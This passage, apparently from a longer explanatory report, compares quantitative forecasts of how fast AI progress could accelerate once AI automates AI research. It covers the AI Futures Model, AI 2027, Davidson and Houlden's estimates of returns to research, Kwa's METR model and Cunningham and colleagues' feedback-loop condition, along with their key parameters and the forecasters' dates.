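The developers similarly found that, at a given b, takeoff is faster in the newer model than in AI 2027's, which held training compute fixed. A brief investigation suggested that growing compute was the main reason. Despite its higher median b, the newer model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median. It also assigns a lower probability to very slow takeoffs, because a company whose software progress stalls can wait for more compute.

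### Which parameters matter most

In the developers' sensitivity analysis, the time from automated coder to superintelligence depends most on the taste slope, which is how much AI taste improves as effective compute grows. The slope determines m, so it changes both b and how much software progress each doubling of taste requires.

Unfavourable values of six other parameters could each stretch this period beyond six and a half years:

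- the best researcher's taste relative to the median
- the automated coder's taste when it arrives
- the slowdown from having a tenth of the experiment compute
- the speedup from unlimited coding labour
- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024
- how far above the best researcher an AI has to be before it outperforms top experts at almost every cognitive task.

Software growth in 2024 probably matters because it helps determine β. In the growth equation, software (S) grows steadily when research effort grows β times as fast as S. For a given growth in effort, faster software growth in 2024 therefore implies a lower β, meaning that the difficulty of finding improvements rose more slowly.

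The last parameter on the list translates research skill into general ability. An AI could be superhuman at choosing experiments and still be worse than a good lawyer at law. The developers call this translation very rough, so a forecast date for superintelligence is less reliable than one for full automation of research.

Takeoff in the December model is also slower when it starts later, mainly because the model assumes that compute is growing more slowly by then. A commenter noticed that changing a parameter for how METR's time horizon grows, which should affect only when the automated coder arrives, also lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to over four. A developer thought the later start was the likely reason and tested this by delaying the automated coder to about the start of 2040 in two different ways. In both cases, superintelligence followed four years and two months later.

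Fast takeoffs also tend to come early because some of the same parameters speed up progress before and after full automation. Among simulations in which AI 2027's superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have a b below AI 2027's value, compared with 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure he believes this pattern. He suspects a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because companies would have far more chips by then.

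### What the forecasters predicted

Lifland and Kokotajlo each ran the model with their own parameters, then adjusted the results by judgement. Their December 2025 forecasts were as follows.

| Forecast | Model output | Personal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland: median date of the automated coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland: automated coder to superintelligence, median | about 5 years | about 2 years |
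| Lifland: chance that this takes under a year | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland: chance that this takes under three years | 43% | 60% |
| Kokotajlo: median date of the automated coder | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo: median date of the superhuman AI researcher | 2030 | 2031 |

Lifland expected coding automation to arrive later than the model predicts, because of unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data. But he expected a faster takeoff, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because companies could shift to research that needs less compute. His median takeoff time is less than half the model's, so the "two years" figure mostly reflects his judgement of what the formulas omit.

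Kokotajlo's personal median for takeoff was about a year and a half. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates, and thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence on particular parameters. He also widened his range of dates, giving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no human-level AI by 2050.

The 2026 revisions are mostly about when AI will automate coding. In April, the forecasters revised their estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding. In August, the AI Futures Project added measured uplift and AI company revenue as ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs.

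The S-shaped automation curve makes uplift convenient to extrapolate. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share f of the tasks instantly, work goes 1/(1−f) times as fast, so uplift minus 1 equals f/(1−f). On a logistic curve that levels off at exactly 100%, uplift minus 1 grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in effective compute. The AI Futures Model's curve levels off slightly above 100% because its developers think AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. This makes the doubling time of uplift minus 1 shorten as the automated coder approaches.

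A better estimate of the automated coder's date doesn't change m or β, so it is little help in predicting whether progress accelerates afterwards. The August revision that affected takeoff was the added training time, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

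### Estimating returns from past progress

In the model published by Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate r from history instead of from researchers' taste. They define r as the number of times software doubles when total research doubles, again counting better AI as extra workers. As in AI 2027, progress accelerates if r is above 1.

The analysis starts from an Epoch AI estimate for image recognition, in which each doubling of total research produced 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. It then adjusts this figure for differences between image recognition and a company that has just automated its research with AI.

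| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: past gains in training efficiency | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| AI also improves after its main training run, for instance through fine-tuning | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware arrives for which to invent new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns have declined by the time AI automates research | 1.2 |

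Most of these steps are judgements. Without the first adjustment, the same calculation gives an r of about 0.6, and progress slows down. Without the adjustment for larger hardware, it gives about 2.1. The starting point is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, and its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a chance of about 60% that progress accelerates after full automation. The AI Futures Model gives a lower figure, 38%, but that is the chance of acceleration from taste alone.

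An r of 1.2 corresponds to a b of 0.89. Davidson and Houlden time doublings of software instead of doublings of uplift, so their formula has an extra factor, p, in the exponent:

length of one doubling ÷ length of the last = 2^(p(1/r − 1))

At their median settings p is 0.3. Each doubling of software raises research effort by only 23%, so the time per doubling changes slowly.

With median values, little of the progress their model predicts comes from acceleration. They assume that software now doubles every three months and that full automation makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. As software approaches its limits, r falls, and it drops below 1 after about seven doublings. By then a doubling takes about 10 days, and later ones take longer. Software doubles about 25 times in the first year, as much as in six years at the recent pace. The size of the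 initial speedup matters as much as whether r is above or below 1. Software still doubles about 15 times in the first year with an r of 0.8, and about 17 times with an r of 1.2 but half the initial speedup.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that, with no new chips, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. They define a year of progress as the combined gains from chips and software at recent rates, so making three years of progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software improvements. They place AI 2027's median forecast among the fastest fifth of their own outcomes.

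### Why AI 2027's returns were higher

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated r from how long people would need to make each advance without AI help. They assumed that an AI matching a company's median researcher would have taken ten years of research at the 2025 pace, and that human researchers would need five more years to build one matching the company's best researcher. That raises the total research from 10 to 15 years, or 0.58 doublings. From their researcher survey, they estimated that going from the median-level AI to the best-level one would make research about five times as fast, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4. If the step takes ten years instead of five, r is 2.3.

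Davidson and Houlden also had an r of 4 before they made any downward adjustments. The match is a coincidence, since the two calculations use different evidence, but it shows where the two pairs disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute their higher value to the weight they put on jumps in the quality of AI rather than the number of copies. They also assumed fixed hardware and tried to allow for diminishing returns when they guessed the five years. If those guesses were too optimistic, r is too high. The value of r depends just as much on the assumed ten years. If the median-level AI had taken twenty years of research, five more years would be only 0.32 doublings, and r would be about 7.

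Kokotajlo and Lifland also used the five-year guess to estimate the next step, from the best researcher to a superintelligent AI researcher. This gap is twice as large, so they assumed that crossing it takes twice as many doublings of total research. The total therefore has to rise from 15 years to 15 × 1.5², or about 34, which would take human researchers another 19 years. AI that speeds up research 25-fold at first and 250-fold at the end would take about four months. The 80% interval for the 19-year estimate is 2.3 to 380 years. For the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, their median was 95 years of human research, and the interval extends to a million years.

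In the simulation behind AI 2027, r varied by stage instead of being fixed at 4. The developers later calculated implied values between 1.56 and 2.77, which means each doubling of uplift took between 64% and 78% as long as the last.

### A forecast that leaves out taste

Kwa's model, published by METR in February 2026, tests how much of the forecast survives without a separate factor for taste. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Research progress follows the same growth equation, but effort depends only on labour and compute:

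research effort = (L ÷ (1−f))^α × C^ζ

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so as f rises, the same staff puts more labour into each of them. The share f rises with effective compute along a logistic curve that never reaches 100%.

Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and half of research tasks in January 2026, which would make labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive, and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. His median date for 99% automation is 2032. Several of his assumptions are intentionally pessimistic, such as ruling out full automation, but his choice of a Cobb-Douglas function brings the date forward. The results depend most on β and how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Even with a β of 0.9, the median date moves only to 2034. Kwa expects any reasonable model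 to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

These dates depend partly on the assumptions that compute grows 2.6-fold and the research workforce doubles each year until 2029. With that growth, software would improve quickly even if AI did little to speed up research. Kwa also doubts that anyone could test the model on data from before 2026, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

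Progress in the model can't accelerate without limit. When f is close to 1, 1/(1−f) grows roughly as effective compute to the power v, where v is the steepness of the automation curve. With L and C fixed, research effort then grows as S^(αv), so αv corresponds to m in the AI Futures Model. Within Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the difficulty of finding improvements always rises faster than AI raises research effort. Growth could be faster than exponential only if compute or labour grew faster than exponentially.

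Kwa therefore presents the model as a forecast of when AI automates research, not of what happens afterwards. He notes that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes research many times more efficient.

### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition for acceleration that doesn't require a separate factor for taste. They describe AI progress as a network in which each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. They multiply the elasticities along a feedback loop to find its strength. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops through software efficiency add up to more than 1.

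Their basic model has two loops. Existing software makes further improvements easier or harder to find, and better software produces more capable AI, which finds improvements faster. In the AI Futures Model after full automation, with throughput fixed, the strengths of these loops are 1 − β and m, respectively. The condition becomes 1 − β + m > 1, the same as for the taste-only singularity. At Lifland's median values the sum is 0.93, so the condition is not met.

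Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity has risen 9% per capability point. Acceleration would need 15%, so by this estimate the second loop has about 60% of the required strength. This is comparable to an r of 0.6, but it describes today's partly automated research, whereas the AI Futures Model's 0.79 is for taste alone after full automation. They also think the feedback has been getting stronger, so the present shortfall doesn't rule out acceleration soon.

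In their models, automating research isn't enough to guarantee an intelligence explosion. Ideas can get harder to find faster than AI improves, or a scarce input can limit how much research speeds up as AI improves. Before full automation, that input could be human researchers, if AI can write code but lacks research taste. Progress can also accelerate only until some other input runs short. The statistician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, because it could design even better machines.

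In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call their parameter estimates "very loose" and a first draft. The most uncertain link is the one from more capable AI to faster algorithmic progress, which research taste is supposed to describe. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What depends on separating taste from throughput

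The forecast that AI will automate nearly all AI research in the early 2030s doesn't depend on treating taste separately. Kwa makes this forecast without a taste factor, and in the AI Futures Model, taste hardly affects when the automated coder arrives because AI still chooses few of the experiments. The conclusion that progress could accelerate after full automation doesn't depend on a separate taste factor either, since Davidson and Houlden reach a similar conclusion by counting better AI as more workers.

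However, they can do so only because their formula puts no limit on what labour can achieve with fixed compute. If there were a limit and better judgement counted as labour, research effort would eventually stop rising and growth would have to slow. The AI Futures Model has a limit and still allows a singularity on a fixed stock of chips, but only because it keeps taste separate from throughput.

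In Kwa's model, coding and choosing experiments are a single skill, so there is also no gap between the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher. Two forecasters with the same data on AI progress could therefore disagree about whether there will be a pause after coding is automated, during which people still choose the experiments.
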